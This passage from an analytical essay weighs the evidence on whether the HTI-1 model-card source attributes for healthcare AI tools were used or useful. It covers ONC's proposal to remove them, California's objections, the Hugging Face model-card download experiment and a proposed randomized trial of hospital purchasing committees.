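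None of this shows that anyone read a source attribute. The hospital inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became available. CHAI's members include technology companies and academics as well as hospitals. They had all joined an organisation that promotes model cards, and it is easy to call transparency important in a survey. The 36 health systems had cards, but learning whether staff used them would require counting how often staff opened a card or changed a decision because of one.

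The letter is more persuasive on who might need the attributes. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a healthcare provider must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. Several source attributes disclosed this. A hospital's compliance officer could check the list in a few minutes instead of writing to the vendor, who may not reply.

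According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters agreed with California and opposed removing the model cards. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement, reasoning that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Its point about the FDA applies better to a bleeding detector than to many of the tools built into health records, which the FDA doesn't review. The number of comments doesn't measure how many people read the cards, because supporters of a rule have more reason to write in when the government plans to scrap it.

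*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that respondents from the health sector also wanted the health department to help them govern AI and evaluate tools. Department leaders presented these findings in June 2026, six months after ONC had proposed removing one of the few federal requirements that gave hospitals information they could use to evaluate such tools.

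### Other explanations for low use

Suppose that ONC is right and very few people opened the attributes. Whether they were worthless then depends on why.

Even the low use is uncertain. A lack of public evidence would count for a lot if reading normally left public traces, but a committee that reads a model card has no reason to announce it, and access logs stay with the vendor or the hospital. Say there is a 95% chance of finding no public evidence if almost nobody reads the attributes, and an 85% chance if many committees do. Someone who started at even odds should then put the probability of low use at

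0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The two starting percentages are invented, but any pair this close together would barely change a reader's mind.

The next problem is how little time had passed. Vendors had to supply the attributes by 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The EHR Association wrote its letter about fifteen weeks later, and ONC published its proposal just before the first anniversary. A hospital that signed a three-year contract for a sepsis model in 2023 might have had no reason to compare products until 2026. One year is also too short to disprove a ten-year estimate of savings, though ONC could fairly have expected some early sign of them.

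Placement may have mattered too, since vendors didn't have to show the attributes on the main screen. If one clinician in 20 clicks on an alert for details, and one in 20 of those follows a link to another page, one alert in 400 leads to someone reading the attributes. Better placement would raise that number, but it probably wouldn't make them more useful to the clinician. ONC and the vendors are probably right on this point, because a doctor who gets a sepsis alert needs to examine the patient, and the demographics of the training data are little help at that moment.

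The better objection is that ONC looked for the wrong readers. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from an association of health information professionals, describes the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. An organisation makes that judgment a few times at most. If five committee members each open a record once, and the model then processes 40,000 scans in a year, there is one reading for every 8,000 scans. A measure of use per patient would show almost no use, even though those five readings could determine whether an unsuitable model processes all 40,000 scans.

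Software could also read the records, but a count of doctors, nurses and administrators wouldn't include it. A program that compares each scan's header with the model's record might consult the record 40,000 times a year without anyone opening it. This doesn't strengthen the case for HTI-1's source attributes, because they are plain-language descriptions that a program can't easily compare with anything. It does matter for structured imaging records, whose value ONC's evidence doesn't address.

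Poor content alone could cause low use. HTI-1 required some of the most useful attributes, including external validation, only when they were available. A committee that found "not available" in three records would have little reason to open a fourth. California's attorney general made a similar point and concluded that ONC should revise what the cards contain instead of abolishing them.

Still, the supporters had over a year and a public comment period to name one hospital that rejected a tool, or changed how it used one, because of a source attribute. California's letter contains no such case. If the attributes had been changing purchases across the country, someone would probably have had an example to give.

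The claim that few clinicians read source attributes during care is plausible, but there is very little evidence for or against the claim that hospitals get no value from them. HTI-1 did not cover most stand-alone imaging products, and their records tend to contain different fields.

### Whether a record changes a decision

Neither ONC's proposal nor California's letter cites a trial that compared hospitals with and without model cards. Sendak and colleagues proposed the design of Duke's Model Facts label before testing it on clinicians.

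Liang and colleagues did run an experiment, with downloads as the outcome. They took 42 fairly popular Hugging Face models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes apiece. For comparison, the team picked 92 similar models at random and left their pages alone. They then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, as a percentage of each model's earlier level:

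effect = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models.

Subtracting the comparison models removes anything that affected the whole site, such as a busy month. The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart:

| Week of upload | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
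| 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The effect was slightly below zero (2.2 − 2.4) in the larger batch, but large and statistically significant in the smaller one. If the comparison models in the smaller batch didn't change, the average over all 42 models would be an increase of about 11%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, inside the three-week window of both batches, and a holiday should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models. The two intervals for the models with new cards do not overlap, so something besides the cards probably differed between the batches. With 42 models and two conflicting results, the experiment does not establish whether cards increase downloads.

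Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a record helps a hospital judge if a model is suitable. Suppose a radiology department with only 5 mm scans reads that a lung nodule model misses many more nodules on thick slices, and decides against it. The record helped the department avoid an unsuitable model, but the experiment would count this as a lost download. If a vague card led ten hospitals to install a model that was unsuitable for them, the experiment would count that as a success.

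One example in California's letter suggests how a record might lead to a better outcome. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm selected them much less often. A record that accurately described the model's output would have listed "predicted cost". Someone on a hospital committee might then have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict, though nobody knows whether anyone would have. The letter's examples of biased algorithms are evidence that hospitals need to examine their tools closely, but not that a model card makes them do so.

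A randomized trial could test whether records change purchasing decisions. Researchers could ask purchasing committees to choose between two lung nodule products for a hospital whose scans all have 5 mm slices. One product works well on such scans, and the other has a higher headline sensitivity but was tested only on 1 mm slices. Half of the committees, chosen at random, would get the usual sales material, and the other half would also get a full record. Researchers would then compare how often each group picks the unsuitable product. If full records cut that share from 50% to 20%, about 40 committees per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, whose software flags the mismatch automatically, would show whether committees need to read the record at all.
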